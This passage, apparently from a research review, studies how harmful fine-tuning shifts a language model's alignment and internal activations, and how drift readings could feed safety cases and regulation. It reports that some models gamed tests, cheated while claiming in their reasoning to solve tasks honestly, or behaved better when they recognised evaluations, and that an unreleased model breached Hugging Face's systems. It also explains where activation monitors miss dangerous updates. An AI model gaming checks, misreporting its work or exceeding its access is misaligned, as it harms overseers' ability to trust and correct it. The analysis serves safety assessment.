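When 75% of the training data was harmful, the drift with reasoning on was too small to detect, and its 90% interval rules out a fall in alignment of more than about 3 points. A second training run with a different seed gave a similar result. With reasoning off, the model from the first run was 30 points less aligned than the benign control.

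That 30-point drift is 71% of the full behavioural drift, the same percentage as the internal reading. The match is partly luck. Kaplan measured the same versions without reasoning in two later experiments and found that the 75% version had drifted by 21 and 23 points, or 53% and 59% of the full drift.

Llama's answers also got worse as the harmful share rose, drifting by 19 points at 75% harmful and 31 points at 100%. At 75%, its behaviour had made only 61% of its full shift, while its power-seeking reading had already made 94%. The reading could show that Llama had changed a lot, but it hardly distinguished a bad version from a much worse one.

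### How little reasoning is enough

The result at 75% harmful depends partly on how the test handles long reasoning. Fine-tuning made Qwen much more likely to use up its 8,000 tokens without answering. The benign control ran out of tokens at least once on 30% of the test prompts and the fully harmful version on 40%, while the original model almost never did. Kaplan discarded these attempts and asked again. In a separate experiment, Kaplan cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and had the model answer. The 75% version then showed a small but detectable drift of 4.4 points.

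Much shorter reasoning had nearly the same effect. With a limit of 256 tokens, or a few sentences, the drift at 75% harmful fell from 21 points to 5. The limit cut off more than 80% of the runs, so the model usually didn't need to finish reasoning to give an aligned answer.

Kaplan then replaced the reasoning with filler to see whether its content mattered. Kaplan first tried one passage about a trip to Kyoto and one about the water cycle, but after the Kyoto passage most of the answers were about the trip. So Kaplan switched to 256 tokens of either repeated dots or one repeated sentence to the effect that the model will think carefully.

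| Text before the answer | Drift at 75% harmful (points) | Drift at 100% harmful (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9 | 38.5 |
| Repeated dots | 14.9 | 30.8 |
| Repeated sentence | 14.7 | 27.8 |
| The model's own reasoning, 256 tokens | 4.7 | 17.5 |

At 75% harmful, the fillers removed a little under half as much drift as real reasoning did. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because the difference between filler and no reasoning was statistically clear in only one of four comparisons, which Kaplan added after seeing the data.

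The model doesn't seem to have planned harm in its reasoning and then hidden it in its answers. At 75% harmful, the reasoning was aligned 94.8% of the time and the answers 95.1%, and only 6 of 349 replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. Other kinds of training have produced different results. OpenAI reports that misaligned reasoning models sometimes describe themselves in their reasoning as having a "bad boy persona". In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, some models learned to cheat on coding tasks while their reasoning described solving the problem honestly.

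Recognising the test is also an unlikely explanation. The questions did look like a test, but answers drifted no less on the questions that looked most like one. When Kaplan put 100 harmful medical exchanges in the original model's prompt, the model mentioned being tested in its reasoning for 75% of the test prompts, yet its answers didn't drift.

### Why reasoning might suppress the drift

Fine-tuning may have mainly changed how the model answers directly, because the training examples contained no reasoning. Kaplan calls this mode mismatch. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that in the earlier Qwen3 models, switching reasoning off inserts an empty reasoning block before the answer, and that the developers trained the two modes on different data. If Qwen3.5 works similarly, even a reasoning block filled with dots might move the model partly back towards its reasoning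 mode.

In larger models, the effects of harmful training can depend on context. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. On the standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, which resembled the training data, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, with higher rates. Li and colleagues found that training on harmful advice caused much less misalignment when the same advice was rewritten as code.

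Kaplan proposes testing mode mismatch directly by adding reasoning to the training examples and checking whether the drift then appears with reasoning on. Dubiński and colleagues ran a related experiment on DeepSeek-V3.1. They trained it on deliberately wrong trivia answers, with a system prompt that presented them as a game. Tested with that prompt and with reasoning off, the model gave misaligned answers 6.3% of the time if the training examples had contained only the answers, and 3.1% if they had also contained reasoning. This fits mode mismatch, since training with reasoning should change direct answers less. But Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning instead gave the model an innocent explanation for the wrong answers. They didn't test it with reasoning on, so the experiment can't settle the question.

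Another possibility is that reasoning restores the effect of the original safety training, which would explain why the model's own reasoning removed more drift than filler did. But when Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested four Qwen3 models without fine-tuning them, in *When Thinking Backfires*, all four gave harmful responses more often with reasoning on. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 7.6% to 23.1%. These were replies to explicitly harmful requests, not questions about self-interest, so the effect of reasoning may depend on the behaviour being tested.

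Reasoning can also leave a bad habit unchanged. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B with reasoning on and off. In both modes, the models gave too much weight to sources with a plausible method, even when the sources' statistics were impossible. But this habit came from the models' original training, so the result doesn't rule out that reasoning can restore original behaviour after fine-tuning.

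Part of the reduction in measured drift comes from a ceiling effect. Reasoning raised the benign control's aligned rate from 87.8% to 96.6%, which left less room for differences between versions. The control's odds of an aligned answer rose from 7.2 to 28.4, a factor of 3.9. The 75% version's aligned rate without reasoning was 57.4%, or odds of 1.35. If reasoning multiplied the odds by the same factor in every version, it would have raised that rate to about 84%, a drift of 12 points from the control. The measured drift was 1.2 points. On this assumption, the ceiling explains more than half of the reduction but not all of it.

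It isn't clear whether reasoning also hides drift in larger models. Kaplan describes a 2025 experiment in which James Chua and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on harmful medical advice without reasoning and found misaligned answers when they tested it with reasoning. Kaplan's fully harmful version behaved the same way. But Chua and colleagues trained only on all-correct or all-harmful data, so they couldn't have found a range in which reasoning hides the change.

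### What correct advice does to the same reading

Fine-tuning Qwen on correct advice alone shifted its power-seeking reading, and harmful content increased that shift by about half. Measured from the original model, a harmless update would therefore shift the reading about two thirds as far as a fully harmful one. Nghiem and colleagues found similar shares, 65% and 72%, for total trait drift in two of their models.

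The behavioural test separated the two kinds of training much better. With reasoning off, the original model was aligned on self-interest 82.8% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the benign control and 44.8% for the fully harmful version. A developer who compared each version with the original would have seen harm only in the fully harmful one.

However, the correct advice had one harmful side effect. With reasoning off, the benign control's refusal rate on harmful requests was 31 points lower than the original model's. Some of the change in its power-seeking reading may therefore reflect a real loss of safety, though not an increase in power-seeking.

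*CANARY* found no signal from benign fine-tuning, but its baseline was a benign fine-tune rather than the original model, so the two results are compatible. Kaplan's result is also stronger evidence against reading a single trait than against the calibrated monitor from Nghiem and colleagues, who describe the seven traits as a joint coordinate system rather than separate behavioural probes. Kaplan didn't fit a monitor to the full profile.

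### Noise between training runs

Kaplan also trained some versions twice on the same data with different random seeds. The table compares the differences between two Qwen runs trained entirely on harmful data with the readings when only a small share of the data was harmful. All figures are percentages of each trait's full shift.

| Trait | Reading at 7.5% harmful | Reading at 25% harmful | Difference between two seeds |
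|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | −1% | 20% | 16% |
| Honesty | 0% | 19% | 12% |
| Harmlessness | 23% | 54% | 2% |
| Corrigibility | −1% | 18% | 21% |
| Confidence | −6% | 13% | 22% |

With 25% harmful answers, the corrigibility and confidence readings were smaller than the differences between seeds, and the power-seeking reading was only slightly larger. The dose series may also look smoother than separate updates would, because all the main runs used the same seed and each larger dose included the harmful answers from the smaller ones.

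Resampling the 115 prompts changed the readings by only 1% to 3%. A bootstrap over prompts would therefore give error bars that are much too narrow, and more prompts would hardly help. Kaplan's estimate of the noise between seeds is rough, because it comes from only three pairs of runs.

Harmlessness may be an exception, since its reading had moved at 7.5% harmful and barely differed between seeds. But it had the smallest full shift of the traits, so its percentages are less reliable. Kaplan also didn't test behaviour with reasoning off below 25% harmful, so it isn't known whether this reading moved before the answers did.

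### A better predictor, or a measure of something else

The power-seeking reading at 75% harmful would have been a false alarm for a model that always reasons before answering, but a correct warning for an operator who switches reasoning off to save money. Kaplan took the reading on the prompt, before any reasoning, and interprets it as a measure of what the model learned, not a prediction of what it will say after reasoning.

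The reading also didn't show when the change would appear in answers given with reasoning on. It rose fairly steadily as the harmful share rose from 25% to 90%, but those answers hardly changed up to 75% and became clearly worse at 90%. Readings taken at the end of the reasoning might predict those answers better, but Kaplan didn't test this.

Yan and colleagues give a reason to expect the two positions to differ. In Qwen3-4B, a probe could separate refusals from compliant replies at the empty reasoning block when reasoning was off, but the two overlapped throughout the written reasoning when it was on. The model's activations still differed between harmful and harmless requests in both modes, so the difficulty was in reading the link to refusal.

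Kaplan concludes that people without access to a model's activations can learn much of what the activations show by testing the model with reasoning turned off. In this study, that test revealed the hidden drift and distinguished harmful training from training on correct advice. The internal reading took fewer resources, but it was hard to interpret without the benign control.

The black-box test works only if the service lets users switch reasoning off, and doing so may not stop all reasoning. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that models with both reasoning and non-reasoning modes can still reason in the visible answer when the reasoning block is empty. If this kind of reasoning also hides drift, a test with reasoning switched off would underestimate how much the model has changed.

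## How a drift measurement enters a safety case

A safety case sets out a developer's claims about a model and the conditions of its use. What a drift reading means for safety depends on those claims, as Kaplan's power-seeking reading illustrates.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says a developer needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is true or false, evidence as an artefact such as a test result, and an argument as the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim.

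Suppose a hospital claims that its chatbot, with reasoning on, gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations with patients. The evidence is a test of 5,000 conversations in which graders found no dangerous advice. This puts the rate below about 0.6 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. The argument also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that the graders can recognise dangerous advice. A reason to doubt any of these steps is called a defeater.

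*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for defeaters in a real safety case. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because it did poorly on tests of stealth and of awareness of its own situation. The reviewers judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model lacked these abilities on the tested tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked them in deployment.

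### The premise that old evidence still applies

If the hospital now fine-tunes its chatbot on discharge letters, the 5,000 test conversations come from a model it no longer runs. To keep using them as evidence, the hospital needs the premise that evidence gathered on the old version still applies to the new one (a carry-over premise). *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on self-improving robots, says more generally that developers can reuse safety evidence only while its assumptions and statistical bounds remain valid.

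Google DeepMind relies on a premise of this kind. According to Barrett and colleagues, the company assumes in its Gemini 2.5 Pro model card that if a model stays below an alert threshold for a dangerous capability, models developed before the next regular test won't reach the dangerous level either. The reviewers object that developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that the model must lack for the safety case to hold. They recommend that a safety case specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

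Lee and colleagues offer a template for arguing that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer shows that it followed its change procedure, that there was no statistically significant degradation on safety benchmarks, and that its running indicators are within bounds. It also keeps an audit trail of the approval. An update can meet the benchmark condition even when harmful answers become much more common in testing. For example, if harmful answers triple from 3 to 9 on a set of 300 test prompts, the difference isn't significant at the 5% level, so the update passes.

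A non-inferiority test, which Lee and colleagues use in another of their templates, avoids this problem. The developer must show that the new version is worse by no more than a chosen margin. In the example, the data are compatible with a rise of up to about 3.9 percentage points, so the update would fail with a margin of 1 point. The developer should also compare the new version with the one whose safety it assessed, not with the most recent one. Otherwise, ten updates that each add 1 point of harm could together add 10 points without any of them failing.

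Old evidence can also count in part. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer. Difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so an assessor is 90% confident that the car is at least as safe in summer. The paper then calculates the lowest confidence in the car's safety that is consistent with this belief and a few other stated assumptions.

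After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 scenarios. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9%, roughly the same gain as 120 more summer scenarios. Further winter driving adds little, because the assessor's assumptions limit how much winter results can count.

In the example, the driving conditions change but the car stays the same, and the researchers leave software updates to future work. For an updated language model, a drift reading might help an assessor decide how confident to be that the new version is no worse than the old one. But someone would first have to establish how often updates with that reading are worse.

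### Safety cases that change with the model

In 2024 Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases, which a developer revises as the model and its use change. Lee and colleagues explain that the proposal links claims to live measurements called safety performance indicators. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) similarly describes a safety case as an ongoing process, and *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) connects indicators to assumptions and evidence as well as claims. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run.

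In UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, a safety performance indicator is a metric with a threshold, attached to a particular claim (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024, *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*). Lagging indicators count things that have already gone wrong, such as crashes. Leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, warn of serious harm before it occurs. A drift reading taken before release would be a leading indicator, even if the model's behaviour has already changed, because no user has yet been exposed to the change.

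Under UL 4600, when an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim it is attached to is false. A drift reading therefore shouldn't be attached to the claim that the model is safe, since harmless fine-tuning can also cause large drift. It fits better with the carry-over premise, which is that the old evidence still applies to the updated model. An alarm then means that the developer can no longer assume this, even if new tests show that the updated model is safe.

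Ratiu and colleagues also warn that a claim can be false while its indicator stays within bounds. They propose meta-indicators to count how often this happens. For a drift monitor, a developer could run full safety tests on a random sample of the updates that raised no alarm and count how many were dangerous.

### Triggering new tests

A developer can use a drift reading simply to decide when to run extra tests. For this use, the reading must take fewer resources than the tests, and alarms must be more common after dangerous updates than after safe ones. The developer doesn't need to know why the reading moved.

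The research supports this use, at least for updates similar to those used for calibration. Nghiem and colleagues recommend their monitor mainly as a low-resource way to choose which checkpoints to test. A monitor with a badly placed threshold can still help, because a developer with 50 checkpoints and time to test five can test the five with the highest scores.

A missed alarm does little damage if the developer runs its scheduled tests anyway. If the developer cancels those tests whenever the monitor raises no alarm, it is treating the lack of an alarm as evidence that nothing important changed. That use needs much stronger support than using the monitor only to trigger tests.

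### Finding which evidence an update affects

Engineers already have ways to trace how a change affects a safety case. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat and Graydon, 2014) proposes attaching a manifest to each piece of evidence, listing the inputs that produced it and their versions. Software can then flag the evidence as out of date if an input has a newer version. In the paper's example, a fuel gauge system for heavy vehicles, merging two parts of the program would cause an earlier analysis of how the program runs to be flagged.

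*Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes an algorithm that follows such links and marks each part of a safety case for reuse, rechecking or revision. Murphy et al. (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, start from the evidence and find which claims it still supports. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) links the safety case to an analysis of how the system could cause harm, so that a change in one shows what to revise in the other.

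These methods depend on knowing which parts of a system affect which results. In a neural network, almost any weight can contribute to almost any behaviour, so after fine-tuning, a manifest would flag every test of the model. Flagging every test is correct, but it doesn't help the developer decide what to retest first. A drift reading can help with this if it measures something the evidence depends on. The table shows how this might work for the hospital's chatbot.

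| Evidence | After fine-tuning | Reading that helps set priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Test of who can open patient records | Reuse, if the access system hasn't changed | None needed |
| 5,000 graded conversations | Recheck | KL divergence on the same prompts |
| Test of a probe that blocks harmful requests | Recheck | The old probe's AUROC and false positive rate |
| Interpretation of particular SAE features | Recheck | Change in those features and in reconstruction error |
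| Statement that the weights are the ones assessed | Revise | Direct comparison of the weights |

The research supports this use best where the evidence comes from activations, because rerunning a probe on its labelled prompts directly tests the safety case's claim about that probe. Trait directions are less suitable, because a shift along the honesty direction doesn't mean that the honesty tests are the ones to repeat. When Nghiem and colleagues ranked the seven traits by how much each contributed to their monitor, the rankings for different models had a median correlation of only 0.04.

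*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) prioritizes which evidence to regenerate based on its cost and its importance to safety. Drift could be a third factor. A high drift reading is a good reason to run a test sooner, but a low reading isn't enough reason to skip it.

### Claiming that nothing important changed

The most ambitious use is to argue that a low drift reading shows the old evidence still applies. This needs several premises:

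- the reading responds to every kind of change that could make the safety claim false;
- the reference prompts include the kinds of input on which the change would appear;
- the developer knows how much drift is harmless for this model and this kind of update;
- the reference checkpoint was safe to begin with.

Current research can't support every assumption needed to base a general safety claim on a drift measurement. CKA can miss the loss of a small feature that controls refusals, and activation measurements won't reveal a backdoor if its trigger is missing from the prompts. A small change can also have a large effect. Barrett and colleagues cite the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which one faulty configuration update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

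Tests of one version apply to another if the two are provably equivalent, as when their stored weights, software and settings are all identical. A proof that a rotation leaves every output unchanged is nearly as good, although rounding can cause small differences. For ordinary fine-tuning, a low drift measurement can support only a narrower, statistical claim.

### What an alarm does to a 5% risk

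Suppose a developer believes, before taking any reading, that 5% of its updates are dangerous. Its monitor has the false negative rate of 1.8% and the false positive rate of 2.0% that Nghiem and colleagues reported. Out of 10,000 updates, 500 are dangerous and 9,500 are safe. The monitor flags 491 of the dangerous updates and misses 9. It also flags 190 of the safe ones and passes 9,310.

Of the 9,319 updates without an alarm, 9 are dangerous, or about 0.1%. Of the 681 with an alarm, 491 are dangerous, or about 72%. In general, if p is the prior probability that an update is dangerous, and FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates, then

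P(dangerous | no alarm) = p × FNR / [p × FNR + (1 − p)(1 − FPR)],

P(dangerous | alarm) = p(1 − FNR) / [p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR].

The table shows how the result changes with the error rates. Nghiem and colleagues' 95% confidence intervals were 0.4% to 3.6% for false negatives and 0.4% to 4.4% for false positives. The second row uses the upper end of both intervals. In the last two rows, the false positive rate is assumed to stay at 2.0%.

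| Setting | False negative rate | False positive rate | Risk without an alarm | Risk after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported rates | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.10% | 72% |
| Upper ends of the intervals | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.20% | 54% |
| Switch to full fine-tuning | 21.7% | 2.0% | 1.15% | 67% |
| Llama, with medical advice missing from calibration | 85% | 2.0% | 4.4% | 28% |

Switching from LoRA to full fine-tuning makes the risk without an alarm about twelve times as high, because the monitor then misses more than a fifth of the dangerous checkpoints. In the last row, the absence of an alarm is almost no evidence of safety, but an alarm still raises the estimated risk from 5% to 28%. This is another reason why an alarm is a better basis for running tests than its absence is for skipping them.

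The reported rates are less certain than they look. They are calculated per checkpoint, but a developer deciding whether to release an update has one finished training run. The study included only 24 dangerous runs. Its confidence intervals account for the similarity between checkpoints from the same run, but not for a new dataset or training method. Even if a monitor caught all 24 dangerous runs, and those runs were independent, its false negative rate could be as high as 12% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, the risk that an update is dangerous when the monitor raises no alarm would be about 0.6%.

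The 0.1% is also only the chance that the updated model would cross Nghiem and colleagues' 6% danger threshold, so a model that gave misaligned answers 5% of the time would count as safe. The 5% prior is only an assumption, and with the 1% prior used in an earlier example, most alarms would be false.

A developer also can't simply multiply the evidence from several monitors. If two monitors with these error rates had independent errors, two quiet readings would lower the risk to about 0.002%. If the second monitor missed the same updates as the first, the risk would stay at 0.1%. Monitors that read the same layer or were calibrated on the same datasets are likely to share many of their errors. Barrett and colleagues considered weighing DeepMind's evidence by estimating how much more likely each result would be if the claim were true than if it were false, but they chose not to publish numbers,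 partly because the pieces of evidence overlapped and the probabilities were highly subjective.

A developer could check its own monitor by fully testing updates that raised no alarm. But to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of them are dangerous, it would have to test about 3,000 and find none dangerous. Few developers make that many comparable updates.

### When the update breaks a safeguard

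A probe can also be one of the safeguards in a safety case. Suppose the hospital's chatbot would answer 2% of harmful requests, and a probe blocks 90% of the requests it would have answered. Only 0.2% of harmful requests then get an answer. Lee and colleagues call this a barrier argument, in which independent safeguards keep the system safe even if one of them fails.

Fine-tuning can weaken both barriers at once. If the chatbot now complies with 6% of harmful requests and the probe blocks only 80% of those, 1.2% of harmful requests get an answer, six times as many as before. A developer who retested only the chatbot would still use the probe's old detection rate and estimate 0.6%. The carry-over premise therefore has to hold separately for the model and for every safeguard that reads its activations.

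Duan found that frozen probes often failed after fine-tuning but rarely after quantization, and recommends that fine-tuning trigger a recheck of activation monitors by default. A loss that looks small in AUROC can be large at the threshold a developer uses. Across all of Duan's updates, the harmfulness probes lost a median of 0.024 in AUROC, but with the false positive rate held at 1%, the share of harmful prompts they caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

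Until the recheck is finished, the developer can keep the old version in service or add a safeguard that reads only text. If the developer repairs the probe, the safety case needs new tests of the repaired probe, with the threshold the developer will actually use.

### What to record

Someone who reviews an update a year later should be able to repeat the measurement and see what the developer concluded from it. Jaradat and Graydon's manifest is a good starting point, and UL 4600 similarly requires developers to link indicator data to the exact version of the system that produced it. For a drift reading, the record should contain:

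- cryptographic hashes of both sets of weights (short codes that change if any weight changes), along with any adapters, the number format and the software versions;
- the reference prompts, system prompt, chat formatting and reasoning setting;
- the layer and token position, and the files for any probe, trait direction or SAE;
- the reading for each prompt, with repeat measurements to show the noise;
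- the matched benign controls and calibration runs, including their training methods, datasets and random seeds;
- the threshold, the date the developer set it, and the error rates it expected;
- the claims and evidence that the reading was meant to support, and what the developer decided;
- the results of any later safety tests, including those on updates that raised no alarm.

The readings for each prompt matter because a reviewer can't recover them from a summary. With only the mean shift, a reviewer can't tell whether harmful and harmless prompts moved in opposite directions, or apply a better statistic developed later. The date the threshold was set also matters, because a developer who chooses it after seeing the reading can make almost any update pass.

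Training against an internal monitor can make it unreliable, so the record should also show whether its readings influenced the training data, the reward or the choice of checkpoint. *Who Improves the Robot?* recommends keeping feedback used to improve a system separate from evidence reserved for independent assessment. For example, a developer who picks the checkpoint with the lowest drift out of 50 needs a different test to show that this checkpoint is safe.

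## What regulators and developers require when a model changes

Laws in the EU and the US govern whether some updates need a new safety assessment, and the leading AI companies have their own written policies. These rules affect how useful a drift reading is to a developer and who else might ask to see it.

### "Substantial modification" in the EU and California

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must show before launch that the system meets requirements including accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The provider must show this again after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

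The definition of "substantial modification" doesn't include activations, weights or any other internal measurement. A large shift in activations is therefore not a substantial modification in itself, and showing that the shift was small is no defence if the system has become less accurate.

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

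The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and developers can use a voluntary code of practice to comply with them. A developer who signs the code writes a Model Report explaining why a model's most serious risks are acceptable, and updates it if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the explanation has been "materially undermined". This is similar to checking whether the carry-over premise in a safety case still holds.

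OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how one company applies the code. OpenAI might update a report if further training materially changed a model's capabilities, if new uses materially raised the risk, or after a serious incident. It also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It doesn't consider an update necessary in three cases:

- the model's capabilities haven't materially changed;
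- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code.

The code's third exemption requires the developer to compare the new model with a "safe reference model" that has already been through the full assessment. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on lightweight capability benchmarks and must have no known difference that could reasonably be expected to raise the risk. The benchmarks are behavioural, but a developer who knew that an update had moved a model sharply along a harmful trait direction might struggle to meet the condition on known differences.

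The code also covers changes in a model's propensities (what it tends to do), whereas OpenAI's examples of changes to the model itself mention only capabilities. Emergent misalignment is mainly a change in propensities, so a developer that checks only for new capabilities could miss a reason to update its report.

OpenAI may also run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. A measurement of internal drift would fit best here, as a reason to run these evaluations. The framework doesn't mention activations, probes or interpretability, so it neither requires nor prohibits such a measurement.

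A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model can become its legal provider. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so fine-tuning it would have to cover roughly 5 trillion to reach the threshold. Guo and colleagues broke many of that model's refusals with five passes over 100 examples. Assuming 200 tokens per example, that comes to 100,000 tokens, or one fifty-millionth of the threshold. The threshold, which decides who carries the legal duties, would be a very poor guide to whether a model's refusals still work.

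California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law leaves large developers to explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial. OpenAI's framework, which also serves as its official document under the law, gives no numerical threshold.

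### Approving a range of updates in advance

In 2022, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve a medical device's future updates along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2024) recommends that a plan for such updates describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks.

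Suppose a company sells software that finds lung nodules on CT scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that the updated software still finds at least 92% of the nodules in a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms than before. The plan authorises the company to release an update without a new application only if the update meets both conditions. Diagnosing pneumonia as well would change the software's intended use, so the company would need a new application for that.

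Under the guidance, developers provide evidence of the device's performance but need not measure its internals. But the format would suit a drift monitor like the one from Nghiem and colleagues, whose error rates hold only for updates similar to those used to calibrate it. A plan that allowed only LoRA updates of a certain size, on specified kinds of data, would keep the monitor closer to the conditions in which the researchers tested it. The developer would also have to set the alarm threshold before seeing any readings.

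The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning after launch. Changes the provider specified in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. A plan for future changes would be much harder to write for a general-purpose chatbot, because the developer can't list every use in which an update might cause harm.

### Triggers in the companies' own policies

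OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harms, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous capability threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already addresses the risks of that threshold. It also applies when OpenAI changes how it offers a model, such as by letting customers fine-tune it or by releasing its weights, so that the old reports no longer reasonably apply.

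Most routine updates fall outside these triggers. When OpenAI fine-tunes, distils or quantizes a model that hasn't reached the "High" capability threshold, it ordinarily requires no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. This is reasonable for the harms the framework covers, since a model that can't help build a biological weapon is safe in that respect even if its refusals fail. It offers no assurance about smaller harms, such as bad medical advice, which the framework isn't meant to address.

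Internal readings may not help much in detecting the capability gains that matter under this rule. In the reinforcement learning run described earlier, a probe for reasoning errors gave nearly the same results throughout while the model learned to solve more problems.

Above the High threshold, safety depends on safeguards such as refusals and monitoring. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards across deployments, so most deployments should need few new ones and little extra stress-testing. Reusing a safeguard built on a frozen probe with so little testing would be risky, since Duan found that such probes often deteriorated after fine-tuning. But the framework commits OpenAI to reviewing its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected, and a failed recheck of a probe would be such evidence.

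Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting the framework that sets these rules. One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another might have reached a critical threshold for cybersecurity capabilities.

The newer policies pay more attention to what happens before release. In September, OpenAI called for safety documentation that would be due during training and would therefore cover changes to a model the public might never use. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and is still working on a framework to codify them. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. These reviews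 depend on who will use the model, so a model can need a second review even if its weights haven't changed.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a risk assessment before the first public release of a new frontier model. Later versions of the model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Like OpenAI's rule, this requirement could exempt an update that made a model less honest but no more capable.

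Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, once required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in training methods, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The six-month rule, part of the October 2024 version of its policy, would at least have covered a long series of small updates. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026 and introduced Risk Reports, to be published every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, keeps these reports and provides for external review. Scheduled reports are useful for reviewing gradual change, but a harmful update could be in use for months before the next one.

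### A published comparison of training snapshots

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in autumn 2025, shows how a developer can use an internal comparison in a safety assessment. The model did very well on alignment tests, but its outputs often described the situation as a test, so its good behaviour might not carry over to real use.

Researchers used sparse autoencoder features to compare snapshots of a model from different stages of post-training. The features that became most active on transcripts of alignment tests included some for fake or suspicious content. When the researchers suppressed representations of this kind during the tests, the model misbehaved more often in some cases, which suggests that recognising the tests had contributed to its good results.

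Anthropic still judged the model better aligned than its predecessors, so the comparison didn't block the release. But it weakened one inference from the behavioural tests by showing that the scores depended partly on the model recognising the tests. The rise in the features would not have shown this without the suppression experiment.

Outside organisations have compared snapshots mainly by their behaviour. In a July 2026 assessment included in *Scheming research*, Apollo Research compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Sol) with earlier OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints on deception, scheming and sabotage. In other joint work with OpenAI, Apollo found that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progresses. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites this result as background to Apollo's new work inside OpenAI.

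### Who can measure a closed model's internals

Most of the experiments in the earlier sections used Llama, Qwen or Gemma, whose weights are public. With a closed model, outsiders can record activations only if the developer lets them, and developers have usually given them much less access. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* says that third-party evaluations have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that, until recently, evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release. Apollo argues that such testing couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator with only one checkpoint also can't measure drift, because they have nothing to compare it with.

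AI developers gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, more access during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

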